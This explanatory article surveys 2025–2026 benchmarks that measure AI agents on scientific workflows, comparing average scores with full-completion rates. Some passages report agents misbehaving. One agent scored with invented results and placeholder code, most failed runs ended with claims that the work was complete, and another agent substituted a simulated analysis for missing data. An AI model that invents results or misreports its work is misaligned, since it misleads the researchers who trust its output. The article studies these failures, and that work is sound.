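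Opus 4.7's advantage may come partly from working longer. On whole studies it took 54% more steps than Opus 4.6 and cost 65% more, and those studies account for nearly all of its 2.7-point overall lead over the older model. It did slightly worse on code. Some of the extra cost probably comes from its new tokenizer, which can split the same text into up to 35% more tokens, the units that providers charge for. Whole studies also account for most of the spending. The best data-analysis runs cost between $0.18 and $0.44 per problem, far less than the best whole-study runs.

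### A new judge

The grading also changed between the two rounds. Ai2 replaced two of its judge models with newer ones from the same families because their developers were phasing out the old ones. The new judge for literature answers gives scores similar to the old one's. The new end-to-end judge is notably stricter and more reliable at penalising invented results and placeholder code, which stands in for parts the agent never wrote.

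The stricter judge should make it harder for an agent like Faker to score well, although Ai2's announcement doesn't give Faker's new score. It also means Panda's 2025 scores of 70.5% and 68.2% can't be compared directly with the April results. If Opus 4.7 scored about 70% under a stricter judge, it probably did more real research than Panda did for a similar score, and it did so without Panda's specialised scaffold.

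Ai2 regraded the older agents and put their new scores on its leaderboard to keep the comparison fair. But the announcement still gives Asta v0 an overall score of 53.0%, the same as in 2025. The stricter judge should have lowered the part it grades, which makes up a quarter of that score. Either Panda's work lost almost nothing in the regrading, or the 53.0% comes from the old judge. If it comes from the old judge, the newer models are further ahead of Asta v0 than they appear, and GPT-5.5, listed 0.1 points below Asta v0, may have overtaken it.

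Ai2 notes that the new end-to-end judge is a Claude model and that a Claude model leads the category it grades. Since the new judge came from the same family as the one it replaced, the 2025 judge was presumably a Claude model too. The two best agents on whole studies that year, Panda and CodeScientist, also ran on Claude. It is reasonable to be concerned that the judge favors Claude models, because in the regrading experiment for FrontierPhysics, a Claude judge was more lenient towards other Claude models than the usual judge was.

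Favouritism would have to shift the scores by more than 20 points to explain the whole gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. That seems like a lot for a judge working through a list of specific requirements, though favouritism could still explain some of the gap. It is less likely to explain the ten-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, since both are Claude models. Regrading the same studies with another company's model would largely settle whether favouritism affected the scores, but the announcement reports no such test.

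It also gives no full-completion rate for any of the six new models. The 3% it quotes is for the 2025 agents. Opus 4.7's step score of about 70% doesn't determine its completion rate, which could be almost anything from 0% to 70%.

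## Do newer tests of complete research workflows show the same gap?

The complete studies in AstaBench were all in AI research. Later tests cover other sciences, and three report both an average score and a full-completion rate. In all three, the gap between the two for the best agents is between about 26 and 67 percentage points, depending on the size of the tasks and what counts as complete.

### The picture in December 2025

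*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), an earlier study from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, found a similar gap. It tested models on more than 1,000 tasks in ten fields. In 318 of them, the model had to find information in the scientific literature and work out an answer from it. Each question came with a reference answer and a list of the reasoning steps that lead to it, so graders could mark both. Several systems got more than half of the steps right, and the best got about 65%, but exactly correct final answers were much rarer. Gemini 3 Pro, the best language model on this measure, scored 18.5%, and few systems of any kind exceeded 20%.

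The laboratory probably widened this gap by the way it chose its questions. It tried them on six strong models and dropped any that more than half answered correctly. This removed many questions with easy final answers but kept questions where models get most of the steps right and then make an error.

The same study found a similar gap in scientific programming. Models had to fill in missing functions in 271 analysis programs, each with five tests. Gemini 3 Pro's code ran without an error 98.9% of the time but passed all five tests on only 36.6% of the problems. In a calculation about gravitational waves, OpenAI's o4-mini replaced an integral with a crude running sum. The program ran, but it calculated the wrong distance and, from that, the wrong volume of space.

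These models are now about a year old. The laboratory tested literature work, ideas, experiments and interpretation separately, so a model's mistake in one could not affect its work in the next.

### Work that is almost complete

Su, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested longer jobs in *FrontierChallenge*. They collected 300 scientific workflows and released 97 of them, covering six areas from quantum chemistry to life science. Each task fixes the question, the data and the list of outputs, so the agent only has to carry out the work. In one task, the agent gets 18 microscope images of cells closing a gap, taken from two groups of three samples, with each sample photographed at the start, after 12 hours and after 24 hours. The agent has to measure the gap in every image, match each image to the earlier one of the same sample, calculate how far the cells have moved, and test whether the groups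 differ. It must submit a program, two tables, two labelled plots and a report.

A grading program checks the files, numbers and figures, and runs the code. Where a rubric item needs judgement, GPT-5.6 Sol grades it three times and the program averages the results. A submission passes if it scores at least 99.9 out of 100.

The team tested twelve models, mostly in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold or OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had the highest average score, 87.9, but passed only 20 of the 97 tasks, or 20.6%. Grok 4.6 in Claude Code averaged 86.6 and also passed 20. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 passed 17 each. Each agent attempted each task only once, so a difference of three tasks could easily be luck. The weakest model, GLM-5.2, passed three.

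GPT-5.6 Sol came close to passing most of the tasks it failed. If it scored about 100 on the tasks it passed, it must have averaged about 85 on the other 77.

The results differ sharply between areas:

| Area | Tasks | Highest average score | Highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | 20 | 91.7 | 60% |
| Molecular dynamics | 16 | 93.7 | 38% |
| Life science | 10 | 76.8 | 20% |
| Materials characterization | 22 | 88.1 | 9% |
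| Analytical chemistry | 23 | 87.6 | 4% |
| Electrochemistry and environment | 6 | 94.9 | 0% |

The agent with the highest score in a given row doesn't always have the highest pass rate. No agent passed any task in electrochemistry and environment, the area with the highest average score.

Su and colleagues work for Apodex and included the company's own model, Apodex 1.1, in the test. There is little sign that this helped the model. It passed 12.4% of tasks as a team of agents in Apodex's scaffold and 10.3% in Claude Code, which puts it in the lower half of the table. Su and colleagues also counted five of its Claude Code runs as failures, although the only cause was a login error. The choice of judge is a bigger concern, because GPT-5.6 Sol graded its own work as well as other models'. But Grok 4.6 passed as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol with the same judge.

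### Scientific failure or missing paperwork?

Because the pass mark is 99.9, a model can fail the cell-image task just as surely by leaving out a plot label as by matching an image to the wrong sample.

Su and colleagues chose 99.9 instead of 100 to allow for small variations between the judge's three readings. But if the judge deducts a single point in just one reading, the average drops to 99.67 and the submission fails. Suppose a rubric has ten judged items, and in each reading the judge wrongly marks down a correct item 2% of the time. If those errors are independent, a flawless submission would pass only about 55% of the time.

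GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that the rubrics matter a great deal. It averaged 91.7 in quantum chemistry and 91.8 in electrochemistry and environment, but it passed 11 of 20 tasks in the first area and none of six in the second. At the 55% pass rate it had in quantum chemistry, it would fail all six less than 1% of the time. So the lost points must be spread differently across the tasks in each area. The agent got full marks on about half of the quantum chemistry tasks and lost a lot of points on the rest, while it lost some points on every task in electrochemistry and environment.

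The judge is one possible reason. It found shortcomings in 85% of the failed electrochemistry submissions, 95% of those in analytical chemistry and 97% of those in materials characterization, but in only 43% of those in quantum chemistry. Agents may write worse reports and draw worse figures in the first three areas, or the judge may rarely give full marks to any report. *FrontierChallenge* doesn't report whether an expert's submission would reach 99.9, which would test this.

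The 20.6% is therefore best read as the share of tasks where the grader found nothing to correct. The share with sound science could be much higher. The average score doesn't measure that share either, because a submission with 95 points may have lost the other five for an error in the one number that matters.

### Claims of completion

An agent's final message is a poor guide to whether its run passed. Su and colleagues searched the final messages of 970 Claude Code runs for words that signal completion. They found such words in 641 of the 849 failed runs (75.5%). Only 13 failed runs ended with a message that work was still in progress.

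The words also appeared in 90.1% of the runs that passed. From these figures, about 14.5% of the runs with this announcement of completion passed, compared with 12.5% of all runs, so a scientist would have learned almost nothing from reading it. Its absence was slightly more informative, since only about 5% of the runs without it passed.

Not all of the 641 messages were false. A word search can't distinguish "I have completed the report" from a claim that everything in the report is right, and an agent that had produced every file might reasonably write the first. That is harder to justify for runs that scored below 50, but 61% of those also ended with such words.

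Visible errors were no better at predicting failure. At least one tool call failed in 94% of the runs that passed and in 81% of those that didn't. Agents often recover from an error message, so a run can still pass after a tool call fails.

### When the evaluator reruns the work

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task with a more forgiving pass mark. The agent receives a published paper and has to reproduce one of its main results using the scientific software of the paper's field. The 93 tasks come from 93 papers in twelve research areas, including antennas, photonics, chemistry and robotics. Agents had 4 to 72 hours per task, with a median of 7.

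The agent submits a package of code with a single script that runs everything. The evaluator deletes all the agent's results, starts a fresh copy of the software without internet access, and runs the script. Only the results of this run count as evidence. This should make invented results like Faker's much harder to pass off than in AstaBench.

GPT-5.6 Sol and a set of automatic checks grade the new results against a rubric that typically has 38 items. A reproduction counts as full if it earns more than 90% of the marks. The rubric covers modelling (whether the agent set up the right system), execution (whether the simulation ran properly), and validation (whether the final numbers support the paper's claim).

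| Agent | Average score | Full reproductions | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 14.0% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12.9% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9.7% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7.5% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| Average of all ten agents | 49.3% | 8.6% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 42.9% |

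GPT-6 Astra came first with 13 full reproductions, one more than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's score includes work by Opus 5, which did the 11 tasks that Fable 5.1 refused.

Missing paperwork can't explain most of these failures. A reproduction can have several small omissions and still pass, and GPT-6 Astra averaged a little over 50% on the 80 tasks it didn't complete. Those attempts were mostly half-finished or wrong reproductions, whereas the typical failure in FrontierChallenge was a near miss.

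The validation score mainly measures whether the final numbers were right, not whether the agent checked its own work. Those numbers depend on everything the agent did earlier, so scores should be lowest at the end even if the last step is no harder than the others. Across all ten agents, 304 attempts scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of them (17%) were full reproductions. A modelling mistake that lowers the score by only a few points can still change every number the model produces.

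One task, an antenna system for a smartphone, shows how this can happen. GPT-6 Astra built the antennas in the simulator, ran the simulation and reproduced several of the paper's secondary results, but missed the main one, how little of the signal the antennas reflect. Among other problems, it had defined a critical length as a parameter but never used it in the model. Opus 5 missed the same result after 450 turns, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 187. On a different task, a device that passes light from a fibre to a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation. Both cases resemble the bird study, where the program ran without errors but used the wrong column.

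Longer runs didn't generally score higher. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 1,024 turns on the smartphone antenna task and scored 15.3%. Fable 5.1 averaged about a third as many turns per task as GPT-6 Astra and scored almost as well.

The successes were concentrated in a small number of tasks. For 71 of the 93 results, no agent managed a full reproduction. That number would have been about 38 if all the tasks had been equally hard and the agents had succeeded independently. The 14% success rate is therefore an average over some papers that several agents can reproduce and a majority that none can, not an agent's chance of success with any given paper. The average score was 84% in computational materials science and 34% for radio-frequency filters.

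### One request in the middle of a project

Scientists often ask an agent to do much less than reproduce a paper. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 requests from the real projects of recruited researchers who already worked with agents. The agent receives the request, a summary of earlier instructions that still apply, and the project's files as they stood when the request was made, including outdated drafts and the remains of failed attempts. Each request has a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no items, and the agent has to pass all of them.

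Seven models tried every task three times:

| Model | Checklist items passed | Requests fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.2% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 89.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 85.5% | 37.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 86.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.3% | 28.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 79.7% | 25.8% |

GPT-6.1 Sol ran in Codex and the other models ran in Claude Code, so its lead may come partly from the scaffold. It cost about $2.17 per run, compared with $5.69 for Opus 5.5.

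The best completion rate is far above those in the other tests, partly because these jobs are short. A typical request asks for two or three outputs and leaves the rest of the study to the researcher. Failures also tended to fall in the same jobs. If the items had failed independently, GPT-6.1 Sol's 92.7% would have given a completion rate of about 31%, less than half the actual rate.

Many failed runs in ARE-bench came close to passing. GPT-6.1 Sol missed only one or two items in 47 of its 76 failures, which again raises the question of whether runs failed only over paperwork. The question is easier to answer here because the team sorted the items by whether they test completeness, correctness, or compliance with the stated limits. Depending on the model, between 85% and 93% of failed runs contained at least one correctness error, so even a near miss usually involved something wrong in the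 content. Correctness items also had the lowest pass rate for every model, so they didn't dominate the failures merely by being more numerous.

Many of the errors concerned requirements that the latest request didn't repeat. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 each completed about 69% of requests when the checklist covered only what the request asked for and general good practice. When it also covered earlier instructions and the project's own papers, code and data, their rates fell to 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%. Some drop was inevitable because a request had to pass every item to count as complete, so the difference between the models is more informative. DeepSeek scored more than 11 points higher than Kimi on the wider checklist, after scoring about the same on the narrow one.

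In one project, a researcher was training a program that matches photographs to a three-dimensional scene, following a published method. One part of the training error was stuck at zero, and the researcher asked the agent to fix this and continue. The agent got the training going again in two separate runs. One run passed all 20 items, but the other passed only 16 because the agent had changed parts of the method. For example, it switched to the squared distance between matching features without adjusting the settings that depended on that distance. Both repairs would have looked successful to anyone watching the training. Lin, Ren and colleagues didn't measure whether the changes made the final program less accurate, so it isn't clear how much they mattered.

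The choice of judge also affects the results. The main results use GLM-5.3 as the judge, but the team had two other models, one from DeepSeek and one from Qwen, grade nearly 9,900 of the same items. These two agreed on 93% of the items, and where they disagreed, Qwen's model was usually the more lenient. It passed 88% of the items, while DeepSeek's passed 82%. A six-point difference per item can change the completion rate a lot when a task has 16 items. The ranking of the tested models changed much less, and GPT-6.1 Sol came first with every judge.

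### How experimental analyses go wrong

*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) focuses on analyzing experimental data. Its 98 tasks, selected from 647 proposals, come from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Each covers one or more stages of an analysis, such as cleaning raw measurements, fitting a model or deciding what the evidence supports. GPT-5.6 Sol again graded the work, without being told which model had produced it.

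GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had the highest average score, 57.4 out of 100, and Opus 5 in Claude Code averaged 57.3. The results don't include a full-completion rate, so they can't show whether the same gap exists. They do show that models are still far from full marks when the data are messy and the instructions don't prescribe a method.

Scores on these tests can also depend heavily on the scaffold, and the better scaffold differs by model. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 47.0 in Claude Code and 32.9 in Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.1 in Claude Code and 37.6 in Codex.

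Zhang and colleagues describe three common failure patterns, with examples but no count of how often each occurs. Agents often know the relevant science but don't turn it into the right procedure. In one task, an agent had to measure microbial proteins in patient samples and found that the raw instrument files were missing. It carried on with a simulated analysis built from other tables, even though the measurements couldn't be recovered from them.

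Agents also have trouble combining images with other kinds of evidence. To measure nanoparticles, an agent has to pick out each particle, separate those that touch, and use the scale bar to convert pixels into lengths. Some agents estimated sizes by eye or counted parts of the background as particles, and either mistake distorts every statistic calculated from the measurements.

The third pattern is that agents fail to revisit earlier steps. In a quantum simulation, an agent varied the numerical settings to check that its answer was stable, and took the nearly identical results as a good sign. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the settings weren't affecting the calculation, which would make the check worthless. Agents solving crystal structures sometimes kept refining a chemically implausible structure when they should have reconsidered an earlier choice.

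The one task that Zhang and colleagues publish in full also shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. The agent has to decide which of five explanations best accounts for the stability of a ruthenium oxide catalyst. Choosing the right one earns 5 of the 100 points, and an agent that chose the wrong one could still score about 93. Checking and counting the data files earns 20 points, including some for reporting that they contain 492,284 numerical cells.

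### Why the completion rates can't be compared directly

That submission would fail under FrontierChallenge's pass mark and count as a full success under PaperBenchX's. The word "complete" means something different in each test, and so do the tasks. Kimi K3 is a useful check because all four teams ran it in Claude Code:

| Test | Task | What counts as complete | Kimi K3's average score | Kimi K3's full-completion rate |
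|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FrontierChallenge* | A workflow with fixed data and outputs | At least 99.9 points out of 100 | 85.5 | 17.5% |
| *PaperBenchX* | Reproducing a result from a paper | More than 90% of the marks after a rerun | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| *ARE-bench* | One request in an ongoing project | Every item on a list of about 16 | 85.3% | 28.0% |
| *SciWorkBench* | One or more stages of an analysis | No pass mark | 47.4 | Not reported |

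The same model in the same scaffold completes between 7.5% and 28.0% of tasks. Its average scores on FrontierChallenge and ARE-bench are almost identical, but it completed a much larger share of the tasks in ARE-bench. GPT-6 Astra's 14.0% is for reproducing papers and GPT-6.1 Sol's 66.2% is for single requests, so the difference isn't evidence of progress from one model to the next.

Some tests use "completion" in a much weaker sense. *NatureBench*, a set of 90 machine-learning tasks from Nature and its sister journals, counts a task as completed if the submission is valid enough to receive a score. The top completion rate was 100%, but the best rate for matching the published result was 47.8%, and the best rate for beating it by more than 10% was 17.8%.

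A common pass mark would make the results slightly easier to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol's failed submissions in FrontierChallenge averaged about 85 points, so many probably scored above 90 and would have passed under PaperBenchX's rule. But the same score can mean different things under different rubrics, because a submission that scores 90% may include all the important science in one task but omit the conclusion in another.

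## What happens in biology, from data analysis to the laboratory bench?

A study with the wrong conclusion can still score highly on a rubric. OpenAI has built two biology benchmarks that avoid this by grading only the final answer. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) came out in April with 103 problems, most in genetics, and *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) followed in June with 129. In each problem, the agent gets data files and a description of what to estimate, but no method. It has to find the flaws in the data, choose an analysis and report a few results. The attempt fails if any result is outside the set tolerance.

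Each problem is a chain of *decision points*, places where a plausible wrong choice leads to a substantially different answer. Opening a file or adjusting a minor setting doesn't count. Problems have 3 to 13 decision points, with a median of 6. Li and Ho estimate that an expert would need 10 to 40 hours for a typical problem, but they give no pass rate for human experts.

### One problem from start to finish

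Li and Ho work through one GeneBench problem in full. The agent has to find which of 60 genetic variants is most strongly associated with LDL cholesterol, the kind that raises the risk of heart disease. It also has to estimate how much each copy of that variant adds to a person's cholesterol, and the average cholesterol of all 520 people invited to a study. The relevant level is the one they would have without medication.

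The files don't contain that level for most people. All 520 have a rough reading from the time of the invitation, but only 235 came back for an accurate laboratory test. For 100 of those 235, the files also include an older measurement taken without medication.

Some people in the study take statins, which lower cholesterol, so their laboratory results are lower than their untreated levels would be. Among the 100 people with both measurements, the average difference is close to zero for the third who refilled their prescriptions least, about 18 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) for the middle third and 37 for the third who refilled them most. Adding a fixed amount for everyone on statins is therefore wrong. The agent should use these 100 people to build a formula that predicts untreated cholesterol from the laboratory result, the refills and the rough reading, and apply it to all 235.

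Those 235 people aren't typical of the 520. Only 15% of the people in the lowest fifth of rough readings came back, compared with 76% in the highest fifth. To correct for this, the agent has to estimate each person's chance of coming back and give more weight to people whose chance was lower. Someone with a one-in-four chance counts twice as much as someone with a one-in-two chance.

The data for variants 18 and 19 are also faulty. Both are corrupted duplicates of variant 42, the one that really affects cholesterol. Variant 18 is missing for 15% of the people who came back, and variant 19 has an implausible mix of people with zero, one and two copies. Each fault needs a different standard check.

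| What the agent does | Strongest variant | Effect per copy (mg/dL) | Average (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes every correction | 42 | 9.96 | 123.09 |
| Uses the laboratory results as they are | 42 | 4.56 | 110.48 |
| Adds a fixed 30 mg/dL for statin users, corrects for attendance | 42 | 7.77 | 117.97 |
| Corrects for medication but not attendance | 42 | 8.28 | 129.65 |
| Corrects for both but doesn't check the variants | 18 | 13.23 | 123.09 |
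| Corrects for both but checks the variants only for missing data | 19 | 9.30 | 123.09 |

Only the first row passes. The last row has the right average and a believable effect, but a laboratory that followed it up would study the wrong variant.

Two mistakes can also cancel out. If the agent adds a fixed 30 mg/dL and ignores attendance, its average is 123.12, almost exactly right, but its effect is 4.77, less than half the correct value. If it then corrects for attendance, the effect improves but the average falls to 117.97, further from the right answer. An agent therefore can't rely on each correct step to bring every number closer to the truth.

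The tolerance is strict, because the agent's estimated effect must be within 0.40 mg/dL of the reference, while the published p-value implies a standard error of roughly 1 mg/dL. An agent that makes every correction but leaves the refills out of its formula gets 9.28 and fails, although few scientists would act differently on 9.28 than on 9.96. Most of the errors in the table, however, are large enough to matter in practice.

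GPT-5.5 passed this problem in 42% of its attempts. If the three decisions were independent and equally hard, it would have gotten each one right about 75% of the time.

In one GeneBench-Pro problem, the agent has to estimate a couple's risk of conceiving a child with a recessive disease, which requires a faulty gene from both parents, after one of them has tested negative. To get the correct answer, the agent multiplies the chance that this person is a carrier despite the test (4.0%), the share of carriers among possible partners (about 28%), and the one-in-four chance that a child of two carriers inherits both faulty copies. The result is about 0.28%, and an error in any factor changes it in proportion. An agent that estimates the share of carriers only from partners who took the test will get it wrong, because they aren't typical of all possible partners.

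### Why the data are simulated

Li and Ho simulate all their data because real data often allow several reasonable analyses. If the answer key accepts only one of them, pass rates fall as the chain gets longer, even if the agent makes no scientific mistakes. For example, if a faultless agent has a 10% chance at each of six steps of making a reasonable choice that the key rejects, it will pass only 53% of the time. This could explain some of the failures in benchmarks based on real studies.

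Simulation makes it possible to test whether each plausible wrong choice gives a different answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer key is correct. Eleven outside experts reviewed candidate problems for GeneBench-Pro and found several errors. In one problem, the reference solution implemented the standard method incorrectly. In another, the grader would have rejected a defensible way of handling uncertain data. Li and Ho repaired these problems and dropped three of the original 103 because of fatal flaws.

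The pass rates give no sign that faulty answer keys explain the low scores. If faulty keys caused most of the failures, problems that experts had reviewed should have higher pass rates, but GPT-5.6 Sol passed 25.7% of attempts on those problems and 34.1% on the rest. This is only weak evidence, because Li and Ho didn't choose the reviewed problems at random.

Simulated data are also tidier than real data in some ways. Li and Ho don't try to reproduce the irregularities and missing documentation of real studies, so an agent could do well on their simulated data and still struggle with a real dataset.

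### Scores on GeneBench and GeneBench-Pro

The table gives each model's best average pass rate over repeated attempts. OpenAI's "Pro" models ran in a separate setup.

| Model | GeneBench, April 2026 | GeneBench-Pro, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 33.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 3.1% |
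| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not tested | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | Not tested | 31.5% |

GPT-5.5's score fell by half because the June problems are harder. Li and Ho substantially redesigned 54 of the old problems and added 29 new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.5 on the new set. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the June scores are for an older generation of models.

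More reasoning raised the pass rate considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 3.7% of attempts with reasoning turned off, 22.5% at the medium setting and 28.7% at the maximum. Going from medium to maximum added about six percentage points but more than doubled the model's output, from about 14,000 tokens to 33,000.

The averages hide large differences between problems. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30% of the 129 problems in at least half of its ten attempts at each, and failed all ten attempts on 59 of them (46%). If every problem had been equally hard, it would have failed all ten attempts on about 4.

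Longer chains were harder on average, but the number of decision points is a poor predictor of how hard any one problem is. In the April results, its rank correlation with the pass rate was −0.22. GPT-5.5 passed one problem with three decision points on every attempt and one with seven on half its attempts, but it failed every attempt at several problems with four.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

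After reading the models' accounts of their own work, Li and Ho concluded that agents usually identify the important clue in the data but don't change the analysis enough. In one problem, the recorded effect of a genetic variant had the wrong sign. GPT-5.4 detected the error and flipped the sign in its calculation, but reported the original direction in its answer. GPT-5.5 kept the correction in its final answer.

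Li and Ho found the same kind of difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one problem, the models had to estimate the amount of a protein from measurements of six of its fragments. Both models removed bad calibration runs and adjusted for differences between plates. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments, but GPT-5.6 Sol checked how each one responded to the dose and left out two that disagreed with the others.

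These are selected examples, and a model's account of its work may leave out what it did. Li and Ho don't count how many failures fit the pattern. But if they are right, testing only whether a model can spot a flaw in a dataset will overestimate how well it can analyse that dataset.

### LifeSciBench and BioBasicsBench

*LifeSciBench*, released by Liu, Ho and colleagues in June 2026, covers a wider range of biology. They consider BixBench, an older test of biological data analysis, mostly saturated. For the new test, 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience wrote 750 tasks, such as designing an experiment, interpreting an image or judging whether a treatment is ready for patients. The model can browse the web but gives a single answer, without follow-up questions. A typical task involves about four reasoning steps, and its rubric has about 25 items.

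| Model | Average share of points | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's specialised model for the life sciences. Eligible organisations worldwide have had access to it since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

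In one published task, the model must identify the cell types in a tumour sample, find possible drug targets and recommend treatments. As in FrontierScience, an answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points, so the 36.1% pass rate can include incomplete answers.

Many of GPT-Rosalind's answers were partly right but still failed. On 109 of the 750 tasks, it averaged at least half of the points but passed less than a fifth of the time. It passed 28.1% of the tasks that required attached files or web links, compared with 45.1% of the text-only ones, though the tasks with files or links may also be harder in other ways.

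Exact outputs such as DNA sequences and chemical structures were another weakness. GPT-Rosalind met 46.9% of the rubric items on sequences and structures, and it was no better than GPT-5.5 on items that required an exact output. Its largest gains were in explaining mechanisms and designing experiments. The weakness matters for long projects because a small mistake may stop a DNA sequence from working, even though an explanation with a similar mistake can still be useful.

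OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, which tests an earlier step, reading an experiment's raw results. Its 100 tasks come from routine *wet-lab* work (experiments with biological samples). OpenAI argues that older benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may be clearer than what scientists see every day. Everyday work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on these tasks, but says models still fall short in some areas.

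OpenAI built all four of these benchmarks and makes the top-scoring models on GeneBench, GeneBench-Pro and LifeSciBench. A script grades the GeneBench answers, so a biased judge can't raise OpenAI's scores there, but the choice of problems could still favour its models. LifeSciBench tested no Claude model, and Liu and colleagues advise readers to keep OpenAI's role in mind. OpenAI gave 50 unpublished GeneBench-Pro problems to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, so that others can check the ranking. In OpenAI's own runs on those 50, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 16.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 4.8%.

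### Novices in a real laboratory

A model that can plan an experiment may still be little help to the person carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. The researchers were concerned about biosecurity, because a model that could teach novices laboratory skills might also help someone who wants to cause harm.

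The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone got safety training and a short course on using language models, but no laboratory instruction.

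The five tasks were measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was completing the middle three. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant advantage, but the interval is too wide to rule out that models more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters.

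The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

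Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with language models than of the group without them reached the step. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so one early lead can show up at several steps, which makes this weaker evidence than it seems. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to language models helped people get further.

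After seeing how few people had finished, the team combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore most likely, but no effect or a small disadvantage is also possible.

### Why small gains can disappear in the final result

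The product rule helps explain how people can do better on many steps without completing the whole sequence more often. Suppose models raise the success rate in growing cells by a quarter and change nothing else. If the extra people who succeed are as likely as the others to finish the remaining tasks, the completion rate rises from 6.6% to 8.2%. That is about one more person in a group of 77, a difference that random variation can easily hide. The real gain could be smaller, because people who barely manage the first task may be less likely to manage the next.

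If models raised the success rate on each of the three core tasks by 10%, the gains would compound and the completion rate would rise by a third, to 8.8%. A trial would still need about 2,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of people to finish without models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer finished, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

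The models also helped less when participants needed exact information. They often suggested wrong DNA sequences or materials, and the group with models requested the right materials no more often than the other group. A novice may not recognise such mistakes. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some practical skills may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

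The trial didn't test a complete chain either. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using the results to estimate whether a novice could complete a whole project of this kind, or how much help the most dangerous future models could give.

### What has changed since mid-2025

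The participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the final weeks of the trial. On GeneBench, GPT-5 scored 3.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.0%, so models have become much better at analysing biological data. Only a new trial could show how much more they would help a novice.

Models have also begun to improve laboratory work directly. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made one protocol 79 times more efficient. In a later project, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of producing proteins. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and used the results of each round to plan the next.

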